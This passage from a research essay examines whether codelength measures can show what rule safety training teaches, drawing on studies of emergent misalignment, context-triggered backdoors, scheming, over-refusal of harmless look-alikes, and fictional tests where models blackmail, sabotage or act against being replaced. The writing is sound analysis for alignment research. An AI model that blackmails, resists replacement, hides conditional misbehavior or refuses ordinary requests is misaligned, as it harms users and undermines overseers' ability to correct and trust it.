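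Oddly, the general solution had a lower loss on medical questions alone. Perhaps the narrow model sometimes fails to recognize a medical question. If it misses 1% of them and then gives the trained answer a probability of only 1%, the misses add about 0.07 bits per question. A model that behaves badly everywhere avoids this loss because it doesn't need to recognize medical questions. But language models are usually good at recognizing them, so this may not fully explain the difference.

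In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the general solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No run had clearly better general behavior at a similar or lower training loss.

"Behave badly everywhere" is probably also the wrong description of what these models learn. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Prompts farther away tended to draw less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts,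 at the layer where it was strongest, so it is likely to be weaker for individual prompts.

Misalignment also depended on format, falling by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same. They also tested whether different datasets produce the same internal change. If they do, removing the direction associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice should reduce its rate of misaligned answers. Instead, the rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

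*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports another effect of surface features. A difference in response length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers equalized the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

The learned rule therefore seems to apply far beyond the trained topic, but not everywhere, and where it applies depends partly on format. Safety training could also teach a rule that is too broad. "Decline anything unpleasant" may be easier to learn than "decline what would cause harm", and both rules would fit a training set whose harmless requests are all cheerful.

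### How norm and stability relate to codelength

Soligo and colleagues measured norm and stability, not bits. The variational code described earlier connects the three. Take a prior centered on the original value of a weight, with standard deviation 1. If training moves the weight by μ and the labels determine it to within s, its cost is

log₂(1/s) + (μ² + s² − 1) / (2 ln 2) bits.

A larger norm means larger values of μ, and a less stable solution needs a smaller s. With s at 0.01, moving a weight by 1 instead of 0.5 adds about half a bit, and halving s adds one bit. Under this code, a smaller and more stable update takes fewer bits, so the general solution would probably have the shorter description.

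Other codes can rank updates in the opposite order from the norm. Adding 100 to each of a million weights takes only a few bits to describe but has a norm of 100,000. Moving each weight randomly up or down by 0.001 has a norm of only 1 but takes a million bits to describe. The norm can also depend on how one writes the update. For example, multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 in a LoRA adapter leaves the model unchanged but changes the norms of both matrices.

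Stability under random noise is closer to description length, but still not the same. It only crudely measures the low-loss volume that Urdshals and colleagues use, because the most sensitive directions dominate the result. Suppose one solution is extremely sensitive in one direction out of 100 and insensitive in the rest, while another is moderately sensitive in all 100. The first may do worse under noise, even though describing it takes only one precise number, compared with 100 for the second.

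### Conditions that take few bits

Making a rule depend on context can take very few bits. If a model already distinguishes a million contexts and treats them as equally likely, specifying one takes about 20 bits. "Refuse harmful requests, except in this context" then takes a little over 70 bits, compared with 50 for the rule without the exception. Both are far shorter than the 1,000-bit lookup table. The counting argument doesn't rule out the exception either, because it permits errors on up to 5% of new requests, and the context may occur in only one request in 10,000.

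A perfect compressor would leave out an exception that no training example requires, because it would add 20 bits and save none. But real training does not find the shortest description, and 20 bits is less than the sampling noise in EDL for 1,000 labels, which was about 32 bits. Even a perfect compressor would include the exception if a few training examples required it. If the model otherwise gives the correct label a probability of 1%, each such example takes 6.6 bits to encode, so four of them are enough to justify a 20-bit condition.

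Dubiński and colleagues showed that fine-tuned models learn such conditions. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry.

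Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a stronger effect. Even when trained on a mix with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But after training on only 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations also behaved well on the standard questions but not on prompts with coding cues.

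This seems to contradict the finding that narrow rules are hard to learn. The results probably differ because training on bad medical advice alone did not penalize misbehavior on other subjects, while including harmless recipes and conversations did. But mixing in good examples doesn't always restrict the misbehavior to its context. Soligo and colleagues still found general misalignment when only one-sixth of their data was bad medical advice and the rest was good advice on other subjects.

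Fine-tuning may make a model's behavior conditional without encoding the condition in the weight changes. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that many surprising effects of LoRA fine-tuning amount to adding a constant steering vector. Adding the same vector to every input was enough even for backdoors, where a model behaves differently when a trigger is present. This is presumably because the original model already processes inputs with and without the trigger differently. A simple, unconditional change to the weights therefore doesn't show that the behavior is unconditional.

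### Which language counts as simple

The harm rule takes 50 bits because the language has a short term for harm. The word rule is longer, at about 251 bits, because it specifies 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. In a language with words but no concept of harm, the word rule would still take about 251 bits, but defining harm might take many thousands. The word rule would then be the simpler one, even though the data and both rules are the same.

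The lengths of a description in two programming languages differ by at most a constant, but Armstrong and Mindermann note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this constant may be arbitrarily large. They call what makes a language reasonable a long-standing open problem. For a neural network, the architecture, training method and starting weights together act as the language. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of robust features, which would let a network learn them from less data. Pretraining could equally shorten the description of a shortcut that was common in the pretraining text.

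Some evidence suggests that the intended rule is often the simplest in practice. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on four of the eight combinations of circle size, color and background, and it also produced good images of the other four. In a simplified version, a small network learned to copy three numbers from input to output and also generalized to unseen combinations. Ge and colleagues then trained other networks to copy correctly on the familiar combinations but do something else on the new ones, and those networks had larger weights.

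This support is weaker than it seems. The intended rule was plain copying, and the alternatives included random shifts and shuffled outputs, which almost any measure would rate as more complex. The experiment had no easy shortcut like the colors in Marty and colleagues' digits. Ge and colleagues also prove guarantees for learners biased toward simple solutions, but they assume that the correct solution is the simplest one that fits the training distribution. An analyst would want to find out whether "refuse what would cause harm" satisfies that very assumption.

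A similar dispute concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers the argument that a preference for simplicity favors schemers, because so many different goals would motivate scheming that training can probably find a simple one. It replies that a goal's complexity should be measured for a model that already understands the world. Such a model already has concepts like honesty and helpfulness, so the good goals may be simple too. The argument can then be repeated for the number of bits needed to connect a concept to the model's behavior, which nobody has measured.

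Armstrong and Mindermann found an ambiguity that no test set can resolve. They split a person's behavior into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Suppose one person has the reward function R and acts to maximize it, while another has the reward function −R and acts to minimize it. They behave identically in every situation, and the second description is only two minus signs longer. Inferring a model's goals from its refusals runs into the same problem, even with the shortest possible description of its behavior.

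### Exceptions worth memorizing

Memorization is not always a failure, because some correct behavior depends on exceptions to general rules. Two ordinary cleaning products may be dangerous only when combined, or a drug may have a harmless-sounding nickname in one city. No general rule about harm would predict the nickname, so a model has to learn it as a separate fact.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate learning can depend on such facts. He divides the data into many subpopulations, such as different species in photographs labeled "bird", and assumes that a learner often can't label a subpopulation correctly before seeing an example from it. In a sample of n cases, some subpopulations appear exactly once. The single example may represent about 1/n of all future cases, which makes it worth learning, or it may be a freak that will hardly ever recur.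 The learner can't tell which, so the best policy is to memorize both. In its simplest form, the result is

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong),

where τ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared once. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that gets all of them wrong has an error rate 7 to 8 percentage points above the minimum.

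Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model predicts it after training on that example but probably would not have without it. This definition covers more than lookup tables, because in his analysis a memorized label also helps the model with other members of the same subpopulation. A model that has seen the drug's nickname once may refuse many differently worded requests that use the nickname.

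Feldman cites image classifiers trained with a privacy method that prevents them from memorizing individual labels. On photographs of house numbers, such a classifier reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training. The method also adds noise to training, so the loss of memorization may not explain the whole gap. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea more directly by estimating how much each training example affected the accuracy on each test example. They found significant benefits from memorization on several standard benchmarks. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later work using mutual information reached a similar conclusion about single examples.

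Description length gives little guidance on whether to memorize such cases, because storing them and treating them as noise take nearly the same number of bits. In the earlier example, listing 20 exceptions among 1,000 labels took about 148 bits. Treating them as random errors at a rate of 2% takes about 141 bits, plus a few to state the rate. But only the model that stores the exceptions will recognize the drug's nickname next time. Feldman also notes that limiting memorization, including by compressing a model, can hurt rare subgroups most, which fits the earlier argument about compression and rare refusals.

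### Codelength on a shifted test set

A partial remedy is to measure the codelength where the candidate rules disagree. The analyst collects requests from a shifted distribution, labels them correctly, and computes

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

under the trained model with its weights frozen. Freezing matters because a prequential code would train the model on the shifted labels along the way, and so would measure how easily it could learn them. As with the prequential total, the analyst should compare the result with the original model's.

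Marty and colleagues came close to this in their digit experiments. To show which feature a network had learned, they built test sets in which only the shape, only the color or only the watermark predicted the label. They reported accuracy, but a codelength also reflects the model's confidence. A few confident mistakes can dominate the total codelength, so there is reason to report it separately for each kind of request, along with the share of wrong answers.

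The method assumes that someone knows the correct labels. When people disagree about whether a request is harmful, the codelength partly measures how well the model's predictions match the labeler's judgments. The method also assumes that the analyst has thought of the relevant shift. A test set of translated requests would reveal that a model had learned the word list, but it would not reveal a rule that fails only on very long prompts.

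Small changes in wording can also matter. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of test questions, which barely changed their meaning. Across 200 such versions of a question, the average harmfulness of a fine-tuned model's answers varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Testing only one wording per question is therefore not enough, at least for models like these.

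Rare conditions are even harder to find. If a model passes 3,000 tests drawn independently from a distribution of requests, the analyst can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.1% of requests from that distribution. The model could still have an exception that applies to one request in 10,000. Li's and Dubiński's experiments both found more misbehavior on prompts that resembled the training data, so testing similar prompts is more efficient. But the analyst has to know what was in the training data to do this, and someone working from the standard questions that Dubiński and colleagues used would have had no reason to ask about a fishing trip.

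## What the measures can and cannot say about safety training

Nobody appears to have published a prequential codelength or an excess description length (EDL) for safety training, based on a non-exhaustive literature search in early December 2026. None of the tasks in *Bits That Count* involves refusing a harmful request. The available evidence comes from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

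The closest published figures are ordinary losses and perplexities. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the codelength per token, but researchers usually compute it with a fixed model instead of adding up the codelength as the model learns. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety data have a lower average perplexity than general data, but greater variance and a heavier tail. If prequential codelengths follow the same pattern, a few unusual replies could account for much of the total.

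### Constant refusals

Many safety-trained models often begin their replies to harmful requests with the same few words. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared the first five words of replies to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary requests. The most common opening made up about 1% of replies to ordinary requests but over 20% of replies to harmful ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot provide information".

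They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, with three kinds of target reply for the harmful ones: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, and a natural safe reply written for each request. Within about 100 training steps, the model reproduced either fixed sentence almost perfectly, on held-out harmful requests as well as trained ones. Its replies matched the natural targets much less closely, partly because the scoring measured overlap with one reference text, while a good natural reply can take many forms.

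Zhang and colleagues also measured the loss and its gradient on four harmful requests before any training on these targets. The gradient, measured here for the output layer only, gives the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the loss fastest. A cosine of 1 means that the gradient has the same direction as the one for the fixed refusal, and a cosine of 0 means that the two directions are unrelated. The bits column assumes losses in the usual natural-logarithm units, averaged over tokens.

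| Target reply | Loss | Bits per token | Gradient size | Cosine with fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 9.7 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed string | 7.09 | 10.2 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 6.2 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural reply to the request | 1.23 | 1.8 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The model gave the fixed refusal about as low a probability as an arbitrary string. The two produced gradients of similar size but mostly different directions. Zhang and colleagues caution that these figures do not separate the effects of a reply's length, relevance to the request and familiarity to the model.

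The learning curves show a problem with codelength tests, which can correctly indicate that a model learned a rule even when the rule is as trivial as "always output this sentence". Suppose the refusal and the arbitrary string each have 10 tokens, and the codelength of each falls steadily to zero over the first 100 replies. The refusal then takes about 4,900 bits in total and the arbitrary string about 5,100. EDL counts all of these bits, as it does with any stock phrase, so the arbitrary string would get a slightly higher EDL. A codelength test would correctly indicate a learned rule in both cases, because a lookup table would not carry over to new requests.

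If every request is harmful, scoring only the decision to refuse or answer does not show whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that always gives refusal a probability of 99% encodes 1,000 correct decisions in about 14.5 bits. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, the same policy needs about 3,300 bits, because it gives the correct decision a probability of only 1% on each harmless request.

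In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, which included nine harmless instructions for every harmful one, the models learned more than a constant reply. They tested the models on XSTest, a benchmark of unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that sound similar. A model trained on fixed refusals refused 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones. A model trained on replies that explained the harm refused 75.5% and 9.6%. The wording of the training replies made almost no difference to how often the models refused either kind of prompt.

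Kim and Kim found the opposite. Their models refused far fewer harmless requests when the training replies had no stock apology. Length does not explain this result, because the longest replies, which had both an apology and an explanation, led to a false refusal rate closer to the rate for apologies alone than for explanations alone. Safety examples made up a fifth of Kim and Kim's data and a tenth of Zhang and colleagues', which may explain the disagreement, but neither experiment tested this.

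### Rank-1 safety training

If refusing takes little more than connecting an existing distinction to a stock reply, a very small weight change should be enough. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that a low-rank change was enough. They took three models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, and fine-tuned them on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming. A rank-1 LoRA adapter made them about as safe and left their reasoning close to its original level. Among the ranks tested on the largest model, rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning on a mathematics test and nearly the best on a science test.

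A low-rank adapter still has plenty of room for memorization. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that adapting 16 middle layers was often sufficient, and that adapting one of the three matrices in each layer's feed-forward block worked better than adapting all three. In the 14-billion-weight model, a rank-1 adapter restricted in both ways would have about 300,000 trainable numbers. Tan and colleagues give capacity figures, which they describe as lower bounds. By those figures, even this adapter could hold at least 600 copies of the table of 1,000 safety answers.

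The rank of a finished update can also overstate how complicated the necessary change was. In the 14-billion-weight model, the updates from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank estimates how many directions carry most of a change. However, changing one direction per matrix was enough to reach the same level of safety.

The models also refused requests from a separate benchmark, StrongREJECT, which is better evidence against a lookup table. But both safety benchmarks contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The reasoning tests show that the models didn't refuse everything, but the models could still have been refusing whatever wasn't a mathematics, science or programming problem. A test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would have detected this.

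Xue and Mirzasoleiman connect their result to earlier evidence that safety depends on a few directions in a model's weights and activations. As part of that evidence, Jain and colleagues reported in 2024 that the weights most important for safety tend to lie in a low-rank subspace. They described safety fine-tuning as a small change to the weights that moves harmful and harmless requests into separate clusters inside the model. Such a change could plausibly have a short description. However, the clusters show only that the model separates the requests it was tested on, not which feature it uses.

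### Why fragile refusals are not necessarily memorized

Refusals often weaken when a developer later fine-tunes the model on harmless data, but this does not necessarily mean that the model had only memorized them. Zhang and colleagues measured this weakening by training safety-tuned models on another 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark that drew a harmful reply before and after this training. "Standard replies" came from the instruction-tuned version of each model, and "explanations" analyzed why the request was harmful.

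| Model | Fixed refusals | Standard replies | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on explanations ended up with the fewest harmful replies in every case, partly because they started with fewer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of harmful replies rose by 29.9 percentage points with explanations, more than the 25.6-point rise with fixed refusals. Explanations had a clearer advantage when the later training used mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with explanations, and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals.

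Zhang and colleagues also computed the original model's perplexity on the safety-tuned models' replies. Lower perplexity correlated with a smaller loss of safety, at 0.49 to 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset but only 0.28 when they pooled all the combinations. This is the closest published result to a link between codelength and the durability of safety training, but it concerns the wording of replies rather than the rule that decides when to refuse.

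Preference training gave the clearest case of a general behavior that did not last. After Zhang and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Mistral model on pairs of safer and less safe replies, it gave harmful replies to only 0.06% of AdvBench requests. The training pairs came from a different dataset, so memorizing them could hardly explain that result. After further training on ordinary instructions, the figure rose to 75.4%.

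Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, used compression theory to explain why safety training is fragile. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data. In a simplified version, the compressor arranges all responses in a tree of binary tokens, keeps the top d layers, and encodes them with an optimal code. A larger model can keep more layers.

Let D₁ be a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, D₂ a small one used for alignment, and D₃ a still smaller one that arrives later. Ji and colleagues write γ₁ and γ₂ for normalized compression rates on the first two, where a higher value is meant to indicate worse compression. Their theorem is

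dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|,

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor", k is much greater than 1 and l is much less than 1. If the pretraining data are a million times larger than the alignment data, a little further training worsens compression of the alignment data roughly a million times as fast. As printed, the normalization subtracts the compression rate from a constant, which would make a higher value mean better compression. Reversing the sign of both rates leaves the factor k unchanged.

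The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The datasets must have distinct and independent distributions, and the probabilities of the responses in each must follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main limitation of their theory. The theorem also describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, whereas a developer trains on them in sequence, changing the learning rate and other settings between stages.

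To test the theory's predictions, Ji and colleagues saved checkpoints of three Llama models during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. The loss was lower for the later checkpoints trained on earlier outputs in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The loss also depends on how predictable each checkpoint's outputs are, so the comparison may not isolate a pull toward the original model.

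In another experiment, the researchers trained models to write positive movie reviews and then negative ones. Models that had seen more positive examples did better at first but declined faster once the negative training began. The pattern was the same with safe and unsafe replies. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These results support the claim that fine-tuned behavior can be easy to undo, but they do not test the predicted factor k.

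The theorem compares the sizes of the datasets, whether or not the alignment data follow a rule, so it predicts the same fragility for 1,000 labels generated by a 50-bit rule as for 1,000 random labels with the same distribution of responses. Fragility therefore does not show memorization. Later training may change a few weights that a general rule depends on, and it may not change the weights that a memorized answer depends on.

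An analyst can tell a fragile rule from a lookup table by testing the model, before and after the later training, on requests that were in the safety training and requests that were not. If the model refused both kinds equally well at first and then stopped refusing both together, it had a fragile rule. If it never refused the requests outside the safety training, it probably had a lookup table, even if its other refusals survived the later training.

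*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after other training weakens a model's aligned behavior, the model relearns it much faster than it first learned it. The same may be true of refusals. A prequential code could measure the speedup as a shorter codelength in the second round of training. That round should use new requests, because a model that had only memorized its old answers could also relearn them quickly.

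### Training on reasons and training on demonstrations

In 2026, several AI companies trained models on demonstrations of good behavior and on the reasons for it, either comparing the two methods or combining them. They measured how the models behaved in unfamiliar situations, which is more direct evidence than codelength about whether safety training covers new cases.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goals through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant's replies in the training transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons.

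The assistant made the right decision in every transcript of both datasets. A counting code needs only about 13 bits to send 10,000 identical decisions, so the codelength of the decisions could not have predicted the difference between 15% and 3%. The codelength of the full replies would mostly measure how much the assistant wrote.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on a dataset with no such scenarios, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant answered carefully. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misalignment as much as 85 million tokens of the scenario transcripts that included reasons. The advice-trained model also behaved best overall in a broader automated assessment. A lookup table of trained situations cannot explain the improvement, because the AI faced no dilemma of its own in the training data.

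The final step, in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's written description of Claude's intended values), was essential. Without it, the misalignment rate was 19%, so giving reasons may not be enough if the reasons are poor. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they cannot fully explain several of their findings, and that their tests cover only some of the ways a model could misbehave.

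Explanations can also determine which rule a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents about how an assistant should behave. The first copy's documents attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the second's attributed them to a fondness for American culture. Both copies then learned these preferences from the same conversations. Afterward, the first tended to prefer cheaper art and transportation, while the second gave more pro-American political opinions.

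This directly shows that fine-tuning labels may not determine the rule. As with the earlier multiplication lessons, a codelength for fine-tuning would leave out whatever the model had already learned from the documents.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to scenarios in which an AI agent learns that it may be replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, documents followed by demonstrations reduced misaligned behavior from 68% to 5%, while demonstrations that included reasoning reduced it to 48% without the documents. For Qwen3-32B, the same two approaches reduced it from 54% to 7% and 14%, respectively. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

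They also compared two documents of equal length that expanded a list of five rules, one by explaining the values behind the rules and the other by adding subrules. Both improved general behavior, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

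OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a negative result in March 2026. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, including why they rejected the alternative, and another copy on documents about AIs that chose badly. After the same reasoning training, the two models differed on multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, but showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations or agent tasks. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so the models never saw the kind of demonstrations that Li and colleagues found necessary.

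A short codelength for questions about a model's constitution would also not show that the model follows it, because the model could answer from memory. When Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits, early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues considered the same risk, that a model might memorize its constitution without adopting it. In their models, however, factual recall of the constitution rose and fell with scores on open-ended questions and a blackmail test.

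The Google DeepMind team also accidentally trained a model to give a constant response. To teach it to ask for clarification when a question was vague, they gave it many examples of doing so. It then asked for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the dataset contained too few cases where the right response was to answer.

Results on durability are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage of their value documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The later training may explain the difference, since only the harmlessness training reinforced the intended values.

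### A test of the decision to refuse

These experiments suggest a way to build a codelength test for safety training that a model cannot pass by giving a stock refusal. The test described below is a proposal, and nobody has run it in full.

The labels should record whether the model ought to refuse or answer, not how it should word the reply. To estimate the probability of each decision, the analyst can sample 100 replies to a request and use a classifier to sort them into refusals and answers. Adding one to each count avoids probabilities of zero. If all 100 replies make the right decision, that decision gets a probability of 101/102, which corresponds to a code length of 0.014 bits. Repeated classifications of the same replies varied by about one percentage point in Zhang and colleagues' work, so the analyst should use one fixed classifier and check a sample by hand.

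Two labels may be too few. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models generally complied with requests more often than they gave harmful replies, so some of their safe replies were not refusals. OpenAI has trained newer models to reply this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares a model trained to refuse with an otherwise similar one trained to give safe completions, which can include partial help. The labels "help fully", "help safely" and "decline" would suit such models better, and would raise the uniform baseline for 1,000 requests to 1,585 bits.

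The training set should pair harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them in wording, length and source. The analyst should prepare one test set of new requests from the trained categories, one of requests from categories absent from training, and one of requests in languages absent from training. Each set should include both harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. If a set has 300 requests and the model handles all of them correctly, the analyst can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1% of requests from that distribution.

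Several controls make the codelength easier to interpret:

- **The original model.** Its codelength on the same labels shows how much of the behavior existed before safety training.
- **Shuffled labels.** A copy trained on randomly reassigned decisions shows what memorization looks like with the same model and settings.
- **A constant decision.** The analyst can calculate the codelength of always refusing, or of refusing at a fixed rate, without any training.
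- **An unrelated sentence.** Another copy learns to answer harmful requests with a sentence that has nothing to do with safety. If it learns when to use the sentence as quickly as the main model learns when to refuse, the codelength reflects how easily the model separates the requests, not anything specific to refusal.

The analyst should repeat the main run and the shuffled run with several orders and random seeds. Donoway and colleagues note that a computed EDL is an estimate from one sample of data, and suggest reporting its variance or a confidence interval. Reordering the same 1,000 requests shows how much the training process varies, but the analyst needs a fresh sample to see how much the result depends on those particular requests. The training settings should stay the same in every comparison.

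The table lists the main outcomes. "Short" means well below both the constant-decision and the shuffled-label codelengths.

| Codelength of training decisions | New requests, trained categories | New categories and languages | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as with shuffled labels | Chance | Chance | A lookup table |
| Short, and already short for the original model | Correct | Correct | The model had the rule before safety training |
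| Short, but long for the original model | Correct | Correct | Safety training produced or brought out a rule that covers the tested cases |
| Short | Correct | Chance or worse | A rule limited to the trained categories, or a shortcut |
| Short | Harmful ones correct, look-alikes refused | Harmful ones correct, look-alikes refused | A rule that is too broad, such as a list of dangerous words |
| Long | Correct | Correct | A rule that the model learned late |
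| Far above the uniform baseline | All refused | All refused | A constant refusal |

Several rows have the same codelength and can be told apart only by their test results. The codelength mainly shows how quickly the model learned and whether it needed safety training at all. Even correct results in every column don't show what the model would do under a condition that no test set includes. Donoway and colleagues similarly note that EDL measures improvement in prediction but not whether it came from understanding, pattern matching or memorization.

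### Preference training and reinforcement learning

The proposed test applies most directly to supervised fine-tuning, where each request has one target decision. Donoway and colleagues limit their theory to that case and say it needs further development to cover reinforcement learning and preference optimization.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is computed from a predicted probability that the preferred reply is better. That probability starts at one half, so encoding each preference initially takes one bit. An analyst could add up the losses over the first pass through the data to get a prequential codelength for the preferences.

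However, a short total would not show that the model gives the preferred replies. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two replies' probabilities, so a model can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls faster. Google DeepMind switched to a bounded variant because ordinary DPO drove the probability of rejected replies extremely low instead of making the preferred ones more likely. An analyst would still need to sample the model's replies and score its decisions.

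Morris and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail grade in reinforcement learning supplies at most one bit per reply, but that is enough information for a lookup table of refusals. If the grader checks only whether the model refused, grading one reply to each of 1,000 requests reveals the correct decision for all 1,000. Grading more replies to the same requests adds no information about which decision is right.

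A code for this process could resemble the one that Qiu and colleagues use for a student and teacher. The receiver would generate the same replies as the sender from a shared random seed, so the sender would transmit only the grades. But encoding the grades efficiently requires predicting each one, and a language model doesn't predict how a grader will score its replies. The analyst could use the model's probability of refusing as its confidence that refusal is right. This may work badly, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for always choosing the answer more likely to be right, even when it is only slightly more likely. The resulting probabilities would be overconfident, and a few errors would account for most of the total code length.

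### Access to the training run

Developers can repeat or record the training run that a prequential codelength requires, but outside researchers usually have only the finished model, and often not its weights. If they can sample enough replies, they can still measure the codelength of correct decisions on a shifted test set. They can also compare it with the original model's codelength if the developer has released that model. This shows how well the finished model behaves on the test requests, but not how many labels it needed to learn the behavior.

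Even a developer may not have the records it needs. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained their adapters for ten passes over the data, and the low-compute estimate from first-pass losses would miss what such a model learns in later passes. The developer would instead have to retrain on growing portions of the data, which is feasible for a rank-1 adapter and 1,000 labels.

The measures are harder to apply when safety training has no clear beginning. Kutasov and colleagues combined documents, conversations and reinforcement learning, and found that the benefits added up. A codelength for any one stage would not include what the others contributed. Safety data are also often mixed with ordinary instructions, which can change how the model responds to harmful requests. To attribute a shorter codelength to the safety data, the developer would need to train a second model on the same ordinary data without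 the safety examples, and score both models on the same held-out requests.
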